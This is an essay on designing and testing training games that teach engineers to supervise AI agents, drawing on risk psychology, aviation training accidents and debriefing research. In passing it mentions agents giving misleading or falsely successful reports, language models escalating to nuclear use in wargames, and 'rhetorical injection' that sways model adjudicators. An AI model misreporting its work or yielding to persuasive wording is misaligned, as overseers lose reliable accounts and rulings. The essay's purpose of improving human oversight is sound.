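The strongest reason to expect that a game could change how people supervise agents is that people rarely see failures in ordinary work. If an agent fails seriously in 1% of sessions, the chance of seeing no serious failure in 20 sessions is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

| Sessions so far | Have seen no failure, if 1% of sessions fail | If 0.1% fail |
|---|---|---|
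| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |

These figures assume that people notice every failure. If they notice half, about 90% will have noticed none after 20 sessions at the 1% rate. Slides from a 2021 event at the US National Academies describe an automation failure with a 0.1% rate in the population as "Never, for the typical individual user". Given this experience, a user could quite reasonably conclude that the agent is safe.

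A game can show players a failure every time they play. This corrects the impression that agents never fail, but doesn't show how often they do.

### Reading the odds and living with them

People treat a rare event very differently depending on whether they learn about it by reading or by experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students a series of gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons, clicked them as often as they liked to see what each paid, and then chose one to play for real money.

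One of the gambles resembles the choice between checking an agent and trusting it. The player could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average (3 points against 3.2), as a quick check often is. Among students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across all six gambles, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

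Much of the difference arose because people sampled so little, typically clicking 15 times in total, or about seven times per button. Someone who clicks seven times on a button with a 10% chance of a large loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss (0.9⁷). In this group, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its true odds.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found a smaller gap, averaging 10 to 13 points depending on the measure. When one of the options was safe, the gap averaged about 20 points and grew as the event became rarer. Small samples were again the main cause, though some of the gap remained when people had seen a representative sample. Paying people according to their results made no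 detectable difference.

Developers who read that an agent fails once in 100 sessions will therefore tend to act as if it fails more often than that, while those who learn from using it will tend to act as if it fails less often. A game that always contains a failure also leads people to act as if failures were more common, probably to a greater degree than reading does.

But the caution a player learns in a game may fade back at work. In another experiment, people chose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and taking a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. They tended to prefer the certain loss at first, but switched to the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds. An engineer who returns from a game determined to read every plan might also give up within days, because each check takes time and the engineer will rarely find a problem. The amounts in the experiment were tiny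 and the results came at once, so a habit might last longer when a database is at stake.

A game that exaggerates how often AI agents fail can lead players to check too much, but when losses are large, this does less harm than assuming agents never fail. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always catches a failure. If 1% of sessions fail, a team spends 500 minutes on checks for each failure it catches, so checking is worthwhile if a failure would set the team back more than about eight hours. A player who comes away from a game thinking that 15% of sessions fail will check whenever a failure could set the team back more than 33 minutes, and will waste time checking work that would be easy to redo. A colleague who has had 20 good sessions and thinks failures never happen may skip the check on a production system.

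Past experience is also a worse guide if the failure rate changes, as it may when a company updates its model. Carnegie Mellon University has a plain browser game about this problem, in which the player chooses between two options 50 times while the chances of winning shift.

### Simulated experience that makes people bolder

A simulator could also show failures at their true rate by running through hundreds of sessions in a minute. In *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (2013), Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley tested something similar for investments. They compared four ways to explain a fund's risk: numbers, a graph, sampling possible returns one by one, and a tool that combined all three.

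Simulated experience improved people's understanding of the risk and made them willing to put more money into the risky fund. That may be good for someone saving for retirement, who can wait out a bad year and might otherwise be too afraid of losses. The same effect could be unwelcome in a game about AI agents, because a player who sees one failure in 100 realistic sessions may well decide that the agent needs less checking than they had thought.

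They might be right if the failure only wastes an hour. If the company could lose its customer records, the player also needs to learn how much damage one bad session can do, and a fast-forwarded list of results conveys that poorly. Teaching players to understand the risk accurately may therefore require a different game from making them more careful.

### Mice and a twenty-second timer

All of this concerns what people learn from seeing failures. The choices they make in a game raise a separate doubt, because nothing is at stake.

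Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, compared real choices with hypothetical ones. They led 192 students, one at a time, into a room with an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse got a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

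Of the students who only imagined the choice, 34% declined to press the button, compared with 16% of those in the room with real mice. All the students had answered ten imaginary dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Their answers predicted what students said they would do about the imaginary mice, but did not significantly predict whether those in the room pressed the button. Students in the room who had favoured sacrificing one person to save several did have fewer doubts and less discomfort about their decision, and pressed the button faster if they pressed it.

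On average, the students put the chance that no shock would come at 55%, although leaving out the most sceptical did not change the results. Other researchers found a more serious weakness. Answers to the ten dilemmas predicted the imaginary choice and not the real one, but the difference between those two results was not statistically significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this, said the study had been too small to test the difference properly, and called it "far from conclusive".

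It was also not the first comparison of this kind, as Colman, Gold and Pulford pointed out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*. Bostyn and Roets replied that the earlier experiments had involved taking away a benefit, such as donated meals, rather than harming an animal in the room.

### The engineer who picks "stop and check"

In the mouse experiment, if anything, more people intervened when the situation seemed real, so it does not show that an engineer who stops the agent in a game will let it run at work. But choosing between two harms is very different from deciding whether to do a tedious check, and the students had nothing to gain by leaving the button alone.

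A 2012 experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, which Bostyn and colleagues cite, may be closer to the engineer's position. People were more willing to harm others for money when the situation was real than when they imagined it. An engineer who skips a check also gains something real, usually time, while any harm is unlikely and would fall mostly on other people. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied varied how closely they oversaw agents depending on the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and how rushed they were. A game can reproduce risk fairly easily, but time pressure only weakly.

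These studies give managers a reason not to use game choices to decide who may supervise an agent on a production system. An engineer who picks "stop and check" in a game knows the option exists and recognises it as the right answer, which is useful to know about a beginner. But that choice is weak evidence of what the same engineer will do late in the day with a colleague waiting. The phishing trials avoided this problem by measuring clicks on emails that arrived during ordinary work.

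The game may still affect how the engineer feels. The students' imaginary choices were associated with their later doubts, so someone who has repeatedly chosen to check in the game might feel uneasy about approving a plan without reading it. We can only guess whether that unease would lead them to check.

Users also often get no chance to choose. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. Prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files contributed to 31, some of which were also among the 80. Showing those effects might help, since *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) links a display of consequences to fewer unsafe approvals. In most of the 105 cases, though, a player trained to pick "stop and check" from a menu would have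 seen no menu. The useful choice came earlier, when the user decided whether the agent had to ask before acting.

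## How a simplified simulation can teach the wrong lesson

A simplified simulation can cause negative training, where practice makes people worse at the real task. Other flaws matter less. Practising on a menu that never appears at work wastes an hour at worst, and defenders of simple games can argue that most simplifications are similarly minor, because players can learn elsewhere what the game leaves out. The best-documented examples of negative training come from aviation, because investigators look into what pilots had practised before a crash.

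### American Airlines Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, an Airbus A300-600 lost its tail fin shortly after taking off from New York and crashed into a residential area, killing 265 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) that the first officer had broken the fin off by alternately pushing the left and right rudder pedals.

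He had trained in a programme that American Airlines began developing in 1996, after a review of accidents worldwide found that loss of control was the leading cause. Airline pilots at the time got almost no practice in recovering from extreme positions, so the programme had a sensible purpose. One of its simulator exercises went like this:

1. The instructor told the pilot that the plane was following a heavy jet, sometimes specifically a Boeing 747, and warned of wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind a large plane.
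2. The instructor pressed a button, and the plane rolled about 10° one way, then past 90° the other way.
3. The simulator ignored the pilot's controls until the plane had rolled to 50° or ten seconds had passed. Pilots didn't know this.
4. The controls came back over 1.3 seconds, and the pilot recovered.

The airline disabled the controls so that every pilot would practise recovering from a roll beyond 90°. But a pilot could reasonably conclude that wake turbulence can roll an A300 onto its side. In reports from pilots of large airliners between 1988 and 1999, the roll was usually 30° or less and never more than 60°.

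Pilots could also conclude that large control movements do little at first. In 2002, six pilots from the investigation repeated the exercise with different amounts of wheel and rudder. The plane rolled to an average of 104° to 107° with every method, so pushing the rudder pedal all the way had about the same result as not pushing it.

Flight 587 flew through the wake of a Japan Air Lines jet twice. The second time, it was already banked 23° to the left, and the wake would have rolled it about 10° further. The first officer turned the wheel sharply right and pressed the right pedal. The plane lurched right, which he probably took for more turbulence. He made five more full rudder movements, alternating left and right, within 6.5 seconds. If he had stopped at any point before the fin broke, the plane would have steadied itself.

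The NTSB gave the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" pedal movements as the probable cause. It listed both the design of the rudder system, which was unusually sensitive at high speed, and the training programme as contributing factors. Two of the five board members wanted to list the training first. One of them, Carol Carmody, pointed out that the rudder system had not been an issue in about 16 million hours of testing and operation. She added that when a captain questioned the first officer's use of the rudder on an earlier flight, the first officer insisted that he was following the programme's instructions.

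The case isn't conclusive. The first officer tended to overreact to wake turbulence, and the investigators wrote only that the exercise "could have" misled him. Other pilots did the same exercise without ever breaking a plane. But the investigators identified which false beliefs the exercise encouraged, and his actions closely fit those beliefs.

In the classroom part of the programme, a 1997 video gave pilots better advice, which was to apply rudder smoothly and only in small amounts. This is a reason to doubt that a disclaimer can make a misleading game safe, because players may remember what worked in the game more clearly than what somebody told them.

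The NTSB also concluded that simulators without motion, or even simple screen displays, might suit this kind of training better because they are less likely to teach something incorrect. American Airlines has since simplified the exercise, which now includes no mention of a heavy jet. The instructor puts the plane into the extreme position, freezes the simulator to discuss it, and then lets the pilot recover.

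### Recovering from a stall without losing height

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, and the aircraft usually loses some altitude. Older simulators couldn't reproduce a full stall, so airline pilots practised only as far as the warning that comes before one. Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and accident investigator, recalls in Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* that pilots had to show they could recover without losing altitude. They did this by adding power and handling the nose carefully.

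Measuring height is reasonable, since a plane near the ground has little height to spare. But the test discouraged pilots from lowering the nose firmly, and holding the nose up in a full stall keeps the wing stalled.

Cox used to think that nobody mistook the exercise for a real recovery, because he and most of his colleagues had practised real stalls in military planes. He changed his mind after a DC-8 stalled during a check flight in Virginia in December 1996 and crashed, killing all six people on board. The pilots had kept the nose high. A senior manager had insisted on recovering with power, and the company's simulator had made this seem to work.

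On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 slowed too much on its approach to Buffalo, and the control column began to shake to warn the pilots of a stall. *A sociotechnical systems analysis of aircraft aerodynamic stall events* (Sturgess, Parnell and colleagues, 2023) reports that the plane hit a house 27 seconds later, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Dave Carbaugh, a chief pilot at Boeing, told a seminar the following year that the pilots had never pushed the column forward of neutral after the warning, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2010).

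People disagree about whether training led the captain of Flight 3407 to pull back. Cox writes that pulling back was consistent with the goal of level flight that the captain had been taught. The official investigators judged that his actions were inconsistent with his training and looked more like startle and confusion. Carbaugh called pulling back flight crews' natural reaction. Flight 3407 is therefore weaker evidence of negative training than Flight 587. But if pilots naturally pull back, a test that rewards them for holding altitude is unlikely to correct that reaction.

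By 2010, Boeing, Airbus and three other manufacturers had agreed on a general procedure for stalls, in which pilots switch off the autopilot and automatic throttle, lower the nose until the stall ends, and adjust the power as needed. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration issued new guidance in 2012 and changed its training rules in 2013.

Cox counts 20 accidents caused by stalls among large jets and turboprops in the United States between 1996 and 2008. He knows of none since 2009 in which an airline pilot mishandled a stall, leaving aside an icing-related stall just before landing in 2014. American rules on pilots' experience and rest also changed in those years, so we can't credit the training alone for the improvement.

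An instructor who commented on Cox's column had ignored company policy in the 1990s and taught pilots to lower the nose first, and they all still passed. So pilots could pass the test using the right response, but the test gave them little reason to learn it.

### What the score leaves out

Trainees who want to do well pay attention to whatever changes their result. The stall test measured height but not the angle of the wing, and the rolling exercise did not account for the load on the fin. In both cases, trainees could come to treat the missing quantity as unimportant, even if nobody told them it was.

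Changing the goal can also change how AI models play. An essay in War on the Rocks describes wargames in which models looked for ways out of a crisis. After the researchers changed the game, the models used nuclear weapons. The essay suggests that the game's objectives, rather than the models' disposition, drove the escalation, but the evidence is three cases with only a few runs each.

A game about AI agents that rewards speed could easily teach the wrong lesson. Suppose players start each round with 100 points and lose 5 for every minute they take. Checking the backup before a repair takes three minutes, so players who check it lose 15 points. If the backup is always intact, players do best by never checking it.

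Putting a broken backup in one round out of ten seems to solve this. But if the score can't fall below zero, skipping the check costs at most 100 points in that round, or an average of 10 points per round, and the check still costs 15. For checking to pay, the penalty *L* for losing the database has to satisfy:

0.1 × *L* > 15, so *L* > 150

If rebuilding the database would really take ten hours, each three-minute check saves an average of an hour (0.1 × 600 minutes). A player who works out the best way to score would learn to skip a check that saves, on average, twenty times as much time as it takes.

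Another kind of game punishes the player every time they delegate. If the agent betrays everyone who trusts it, the best strategy is to do everything by hand. At work, the player will soon find that real agents do most tasks well, and may then dismiss everything else the game taught. They will also have had no practice in deciding which tasks to delegate and how much access each task needs.

A game about an AI laboratory that shows alignment as a bar from 0 to 100 may lead players to think that a laboratory can measure exactly how aligned its model is and buy more alignment when it runs low. Assessing a real model's alignment is harder. Anthropic changed its assessment of the same incidents between July and September, even though it had the models' written reasoning to study.

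The bar is still useful because it makes the tradeoff between safety and speed easy to see. That may be all a player's relatives need, but the bar could be harmful for someone who will approve a laboratory's safety budget. A designer could make the bar show an estimate instead. Players would pay for tests that sometimes miss problems, and would learn the true value only when something went wrong.

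### Suspicion without better judgement

In the browser game *Bad News*, the player creates fake news to gain followers without losing all credibility, and earns badges for six techniques, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a shorter game of the same kind about Covid-19. Both games are meant to help people resist these techniques by first exposing them to a weak form, as a vaccine does with a virus.

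Several studies found that players rated fake news as less trustworthy after playing inoculation games. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five of these studies to separate two possible effects. Players might have become better at telling true news from false ("discrimination"), or just more likely to call any news false ("response bias").

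The same distinction matters for people who supervise AI agents. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests, of which 10 are dangerous:

| Supervisor | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 5 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| After, if only more suspicious | 7 of 10 | 20 of 90 |
| After, if better at telling them apart | 7 of 10 | 9 of 90 |

A test containing only dangerous requests would show the same improvement in both cases, from 50% to 70%. But by the usual statistical measure of discrimination, the suspicious supervisor is no better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones than before the game.

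Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compared eight experiments with *Bad News* or *Go Viral!* with five control groups that played Tetris or did nothing. The figures are effect sizes for the change from before to after:

| | Players of the games | Control groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Tendency to answer "false" | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (significant) |

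In the largest study, with 13,564 players, players did get slightly better at telling true news from false. But the study used only five news items, and the two true ones were so clearly reliable that extra suspicion could hardly reduce players' trust in them. Four research teams later repeated one of the *Bad News* experiments with more true tweets. After the game, players believed false tweets less, but their belief in true tweets fell by the same or almost the same amount.

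This is roughly what one would expect from the scoring, because players of *Bad News* choose which fake stories to spread and don't win by recognising true stories.

Researchers who work on the games disagree with the criticism. Basol and colleagues, who tested *Go Viral!* in 2021, argued that any loss of belief in true news was small and varied, and probably came from the particular items in the test. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation* (2026) covers 33 experiments with 37,025 people and finds that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general. Sander van der Linden co-wrote both the meta-analysis and the study of 13,564 players.

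This is much more data than the critics had, although it comes from a researcher with a stake in the answer. The data make it hard to argue that such games can't improve judgement, but the replications are a good reason not to assume that any particular game does.

Feedback seems to help. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation* describes experiments that added feedback exercises to two similar games, *Bad News* and *Harmony Square*. Players who did the exercises were better at telling true news from false than those who played without them, mainly because they became better at recognising real news. A game about agents could help players in the same way by showing them which of the requests they refused were safe.

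Otherwise, the game may teach people to refuse useful work. The suspicious supervisor in the example stops two additional dangerous requests and eleven additional safe ones. This is worthwhile if each dangerous request would delete a customer database, but not if it would only spoil a draft. Some refusals are harmful in themselves, such as refusing an agent's request to install a security fix.

### When a language model invents the consequences

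A language model can invent a result for anything a player types. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, says this appeals to teachers because wargames with strict rules can lose touch with reality and because learning the rules can crowd out the lesson. A few of the college's seminars therefore tried a simpler exercise in which language models helped decide the results of each move.

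*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan et al., 2025) defines wargames as simulations of conflicts in which participants' decisions influence future events. If a model invents those events, players learn about cause and effect from the model's guesses. Suppose a player types, "I revoke the agent's key and the deletions stop." The model may agree, even though the agent at the player's company has a second key. Three rounds later, the model may let the player restore a backup that the agent has already destroyed. Both results will probably read well, and a beginner won't know they are wrong.

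Players may also learn to argue with the model instead of solving the problem. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) describes a test for this in a horror role-playing game, where the model must decide whether an action succeeds automatically or needs a dice roll. The researchers vary how persuasively the player describes the action without changing what the rules require. They call it "rhetorical injection" when the persuasive wording leads the model to a wrong ruling. A trainee who benefits from this has learned to sound confident, which doesn't change how a real database responds to a command.

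A safer design limits what the model can decide. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a text adventure in which a program with fixed rules controls every change in the world. A language model only translates what the player types into one of six permitted operations, and the program logs each translation. An automatic scanner flags any useful fact that reaches the player without coming from the program. A trainer for agent incidents could work the same way, using a simple state machine with four facts and a few rules as its program. Players could then phrase commands freely, but could not restore a deleted backup through wording alone.

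Fixed rules can also teach something false. In the same text adventure, a player who completes the task wins immediately, so anyone who stops and declares the task complete is wrong. This rule suits the game's purpose, which is to test honesty in language models, but a person who trained on the game could learn that every report of success is false.

### Looking for a false lesson

A designer can find many of these problems before any trainee plays. One way is to ask someone to ignore the story and get the highest score they can, then show an experienced engineer what they did. If the engineer would be alarmed to see it on a production system, the scoring needs to change. The old stall test would probably have failed this check, since pilots who knew real stalls could see that the technique it rewarded was the wrong way to recover from one.

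The designer should also try responding far too strongly, as the six pilots did with the rudder. In an agent game, this might mean shutting down every service a company runs because one agent has misfiled an invoice. If that scores as well as pausing the agent, players will learn that overreacting carries no penalty.

When the first players try the game, the designer can give them a mixture of safe and dangerous requests and count their mistakes on each kind. The designer can also ask players how many of an agent's next 100 real sessions they expect to end in a seriously false report of success. Zhang's study of real coding sessions suggests about two. A player who answers 60 is probably assuming that false reports are as common in real sessions as in the game.

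If a language model decides the results, the designer can test whether wording affects them by entering the same action ten times in hesitant words and ten times in confident ones. The results should differ no more between the two sets than within each.

This helps only if someone acts on the results. In May 1997, a manager at American Airlines warned in writing that the airline's simulator training was "very likely" to give pilots false confidence, and asked for immediate changes. That August, the aircraft manufacturers and the regulator called the programme excellent but objected to its emphasis on the rudder. The airline reworded parts of its booklet and added a segment to its video, but it changed the rolling exercise only after Flight 587 crashed.

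## Designing an exercise and testing whether it worked

An exercise may teach nothing false and still fail to make players better at their jobs. Research on training suggests some easy additions that could help a lesson last: a discussion afterwards, encouragement to make mistakes, and hints for beginners. Most of this research comes from medicine, the military and software courses, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy.

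### Discussing what happened

The US Army calls the debriefing after an exercise an after-action review. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli count a discussion as a debriefing only if participants work things out for themselves, the purpose is to improve rather than judge, the discussion covers specific events, and the information comes from more than one source. This definition excludes a coach only telling people what they did wrong, as well as a person reflecting alone in a diary.

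Across 46 samples, debriefing improved performance by d = 0.67, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. The paper calls the first figure a 25% improvement, which seems to mean that the average debriefed person would rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile of the comparison group, not that they would do the job 25% better. Sessions averaged only 18 minutes, and longer ones had no clear advantage.

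Many of these studies didn't assign people at random. In 40 of the 46 samples, people performed simulated tasks, but the six samples in real settings showed a similar benefit (0.56).

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) pooled 61 studies and found a slightly larger effect of 0.79. The two analyses differ on who should lead the discussion. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur found that teams did best when they led their own discussion. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary of Keiser and Arthur's work for child welfare agencies, adds that individuals did better when an expert led.

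Keiser and Arthur also found that an objective record of events, such as a video, consistently helped, but Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found almost no difference between debriefings with and without recordings. A record is still worth having in an exercise about agents, because the program can easily log everything the player opened.

### Encouraging mistakes

In error management training, people get some basic information and a hard task, and the trainer tells them to expect mistakes and learn from them. A typical slogan is "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" The trainer doesn't step in when something goes wrong.

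Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (2008), pooled 24 studies that compared this method with others and found that it had an average advantage of 0.44 standard deviations. All but one of the studies assigned people at random.

| What the studies compared | Studies | Advantage of encouraging errors |
|---|---|---|
| Performance during training | 4 | −0.15 (not significant) |
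| Performance after training | 20 | 0.56 |
| Tasks similar to the training | 13 | 0.20 |
| Tasks that needed a new solution | 11 | 0.80 |
| Against step-by-step instruction | 16 | 0.58 |
| Against free exploration without the encouragement | 13 | 0.19 |

The 0.80 is the most relevant figure for people who supervise agents, since the next failure will probably differ from the one they practised. The last row suggests that the slogans help only a little, and that most of the benefit comes from letting people work things out for themselves. As with the pilots whose practice varied, the benefit didn't show during training.

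Error management clearly helped only on tasks where people could see the effects of their actions (effect size 0.56). When the feedback was hard to interpret, the effect was 0.19 and not significant. In one study of database searching, step-by-step guidance beat error management by 0.73. An agent that wrongly reports success gives very poor feedback, so the exercise has to show players what really happened.

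Almost all the studies taught people to use software, and none measured performance on the job. Keith and Frese also describe an experiment by Joung, Hesketh and Neal in which firefighters studied stories of real incidents. Those whose stories included the commander's mistakes later spotted more problems in new scenarios than those who read only success stories. A branching story about someone else's mistakes with an agent might work similarly.

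### Hints for beginners

*Simulation-Based Learning in Higher Education* (Chernikova et al., 2020) pooled 145 studies, mostly from medical education, and found that simulations improved complex skills, with an average effect size of 0.85. Simulations lasting less than an hour still had an effect size of 0.65. Extra guidance made little difference overall, but its effect differed between beginners and experienced people.

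| Learners | Type of help | Effect of simulation with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the situation | Hints | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Familiar with it | Hints | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Students | Time for reflection | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Postgraduates and professionals | Time for reflection | 1.10 | 0.86 |

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's result is the better guide to the effect of debriefing, because they compared people who had a debriefing with people who didn't. The figures for students, which seem to count against debriefing, compare different studies that varied in many other ways. In the few studies where reflection was the only help given, the pattern reversed, and students gained more (1.13) than professionals (0.69).

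A game could give hints to everyone, only to players who seem to need them, or to players who ask. *Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability?* (Chernikova, Sommerhoff and colleagues, 2025) found effect sizes of 0.92 when everybody got the same help, 0.98 when the system adjusted it, and 0.75 when learners chose it. These differences weren't significant. For beginners who chose their own help but did the tasks in a fixed order, the effect was only 0.27. That figure comes from only two studies, but it makes sense that someone who has never read an infrastructure plan wouldn't know when to ask for a hint.

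### A 20-minute exercise

Suppose a company lets agents propose changes to its cloud infrastructure but requires an engineer to approve each plan. The designer first writes down one learning goal: the engineer will hold any plan that would delete live data and approve the rest. The goal includes approving safe plans because otherwise a player could meet it by refusing everything.

The player works for an invented hotel-booking company. Each round shows what a colleague asked for, the agent's one-line summary, and the full Terraform plan in plain text, which is the same kind of list the player reads at work. Checking the inventory to see what each database holds takes five minutes of game time.

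| Round | Request to the agent | What the plan contains | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Uneventful | Add two servers for a holiday weekend | Two new servers | Approve |
| 2. False alarm | Clear up after last month's load test | Nine deletions, including a database called "bookings-copy" | Approve, since the inventory shows that the customers in it are invented |
| 3. Real fault | Encrypt stored data | Eleven small changes and one replaced database | Hold |
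| 4. Uneventful | Correct the labels used for billing | 34 changed labels | Approve |

In the third round, the agent's summary reads "Turns on encryption for 12 resources". This is true as far as it goes. But AWS can't encrypt an existing database in place, so Terraform would delete the live one and create an empty one. The plan includes these lines among many others:

```
# aws_db_instance.bookings must be replaced
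    ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true   # forces replacement

Plan: 1 to add, 11 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Nothing goes wrong in the last round, so the designer can see whether the earlier fault has made players refuse harmless work. The order of rounds should change in later sessions so that people who have already played can't give their colleagues the answer.

The score is the working time lost. Players lose an hour for holding a safe plan and 40 hours for deleting the live database. A player who approves everything loses 40 hours, and one who holds everything loses three hours. Someone who consults the inventory every time and answers correctly loses 20 minutes, and someone who consults it only when a plan deletes or replaces something loses 10 minutes. The best strategy also makes sense at work, where faults are much rarer. A five-minute check that reliably prevents a 40-hour loss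 saves time on average if more than one in 480 of the plans checked would cause that loss.

In a two-minute introduction, the trainer tells players that they will probably get something wrong, and that this is useful because the exercise doesn't touch any live systems. Players who have never read a plan get a hint, only in the first round, to look for anything the plan removes and ask what the removed item contains.

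The four rounds take ten minutes, which leaves eight for debriefing. That is less than half the average in the research, so the discussion should concentrate on rounds two and three. The program brings back the screen as it was when the player decided, lists what the player had opened, and the trainer asks:

1. What did you expect the plan to contain before you read it?
2. Which lines had you read when you decided?
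3. What on this screen, or in the inventory, could have told you that the database would be deleted?
4. What looked just as dangerous in the load-test round, and how could you tell that it wasn't?
5. What could you not have seen from here, and which safeguard would have protected you?

These questions follow the usual pattern that QIC-WD describes: what people expected, what happened, what went well and what they could improve. The third replaces "Why did you miss it?", which would encourage players to agree, in hindsight, that the danger was obvious. The fifth should lead players to deletion protection.

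*Reviewing the Team's Performance*, from the US health agency AHRQ, advises leaders to avoid blaming individuals. The trainer should therefore not show players' scores to their managers, since people tend to share less when they expect to be judged.

Someone who plays alone could discuss the round with a language model. In *Primer*, Mollick, Mollick and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses separate AI agents to prepare the learner, run the practice and give feedback. They call it experimental and say teachers shouldn't use it in class without safeguards and further testing. Until someone has tested such a system on this task, fixed questions and a record of the player's own screen are safer.

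### Four levels of evidence

The usual way to classify evidence about training is Don Kirkpatrick's four levels. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick (2009), in *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels™*, trace them to articles he began publishing in November 1959, though he didn't call them levels himself. Open University's *Training evaluation* describes the third level as the impact on the job and the fourth as the impact on the business.

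| Level | Question about the 20-minute exercise |
|---|---|
| 1. Reaction | Did players find it useful? |
| 2. Learning | Can they spot a replaced database in a new plan straight afterwards? |
| 3. Behaviour | Do they hold dangerous plans at work some weeks later? |
| 4. Results | Does the company lose less data? |

A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. Kirkpatrick Partners' *Introduction to The New World Kirkpatrick® Model* (2021) says only that better results become possible if learning leads to better performance on the job.

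Most studies of training games stop at the second level, and some at the first. In the human study in *CyberAGENTS* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity game run by AI agents, participants answered questions about their learning, engagement and trust. *EduSOC* (Higgins, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) also included a test, and its exercise was much like the one above. Students investigated security alerts, some real and some false, for about 90 minutes and then had a debriefing. They could question AI-simulated colleagues, who were told not to reveal which alerts were real. The 50 students who completed both surveys felt more capable afterwards, but gains on the ten-question test varied between classes.

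Randomised trials of games for nursing students often don't measure changes in behaviour. *Educational outcomes of digital serious games in nursing education* (2024) found gains of 0.75 in knowledge and 0.49 in performance, but left behaviour to future research. Tripathi and Kapralos (2026), in *AI-Enabled Serious Games*, say the evidence that skills carry over beyond the training environment is inconsistent.

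Researchers have good reasons for ending their evaluations with a quiz. It takes ten minutes and the students are already in the room, whereas observing behaviour at work requires an employer's permission and months of waiting. Still, the phishing trials and some of the medical studies show that researchers can observe behaviour at work.

A brief search found no controlled study of whether a game about AI failures changes what people do at work. The closest match was *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), a preregistered study of interactive simulations that explain AI, with participants recruited online. It measured learning through questions about AI scenarios and also collected 18 self-ratings, such as "I can assess the limitations and opportunities of using an AI". High scores on both would not show that someone would reject the encryption plan.

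### A trial at work

A company with enough engineers could run the missing study by randomly assigning half of them to play the game and giving the other half 20 minutes to read a written guide with the same advice. This would show whether the game works better than the guide, which is probably what the company would use otherwise. The second group could play the game after the trial.

About six weeks later, each engineer would receive two fake plans during ordinary work. One would look alarming but be safe, like the load-test plan, and the other would delete live data if it ran. Neither would run, whatever the engineer chose. The safe plan should come first because approving it teaches people nothing, whereas someone who learns that they approved a fake deletion will probably be on guard for the next plan, like the Berlin students after their first missed fault.

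The researchers would count two errors:

- **Missed dangers:** the share of engineers who approve the dangerous plan.
- **Needless refusals:** the share who refuse the safe one.

An engineer who checks the inventory before approving a safe plan has acted correctly, so only a final refusal should count as an error on a safe plan. Before the trial, the researchers should publish how many extra refusals they would accept for each danger caught. Otherwise, a company that likes its game could decide afterwards that the refusals didn't matter.

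### How many people the trial needs

If *p*₁ is the share of people who make an error without the game, and *p*₂ the share expected with it, the number needed in each group is roughly:

```
n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

The 7.85 is approximately (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 gives the trial at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when none exists. The 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting the expected difference if it is real.

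| Error | Without the game | With the game | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers, if they are rare | 10% | 5% | 432 |
| Missed dangers, if they are common | 40% | 20% | 79 |
| Missed dangers, starting near the rate for Anthropic's testers | 86% | 76% | 238 |
| Needless refusals | 10% | 15% | 683 |

The calculation for the first row is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025, which rounds up to 432. The game halves the error rate in both of the first two rows, but testing for the rarer error takes more than five times as many people.

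An increase in needless refusals is harder to detect. A trial with 79 people per group would probably detect a fall in missed dangers from 40% to 20%, but would have only about a 16% chance of detecting a rise in needless refusals from 10% to 15%. A game could therefore easily look like a pure success even if it also increased needless refusals.

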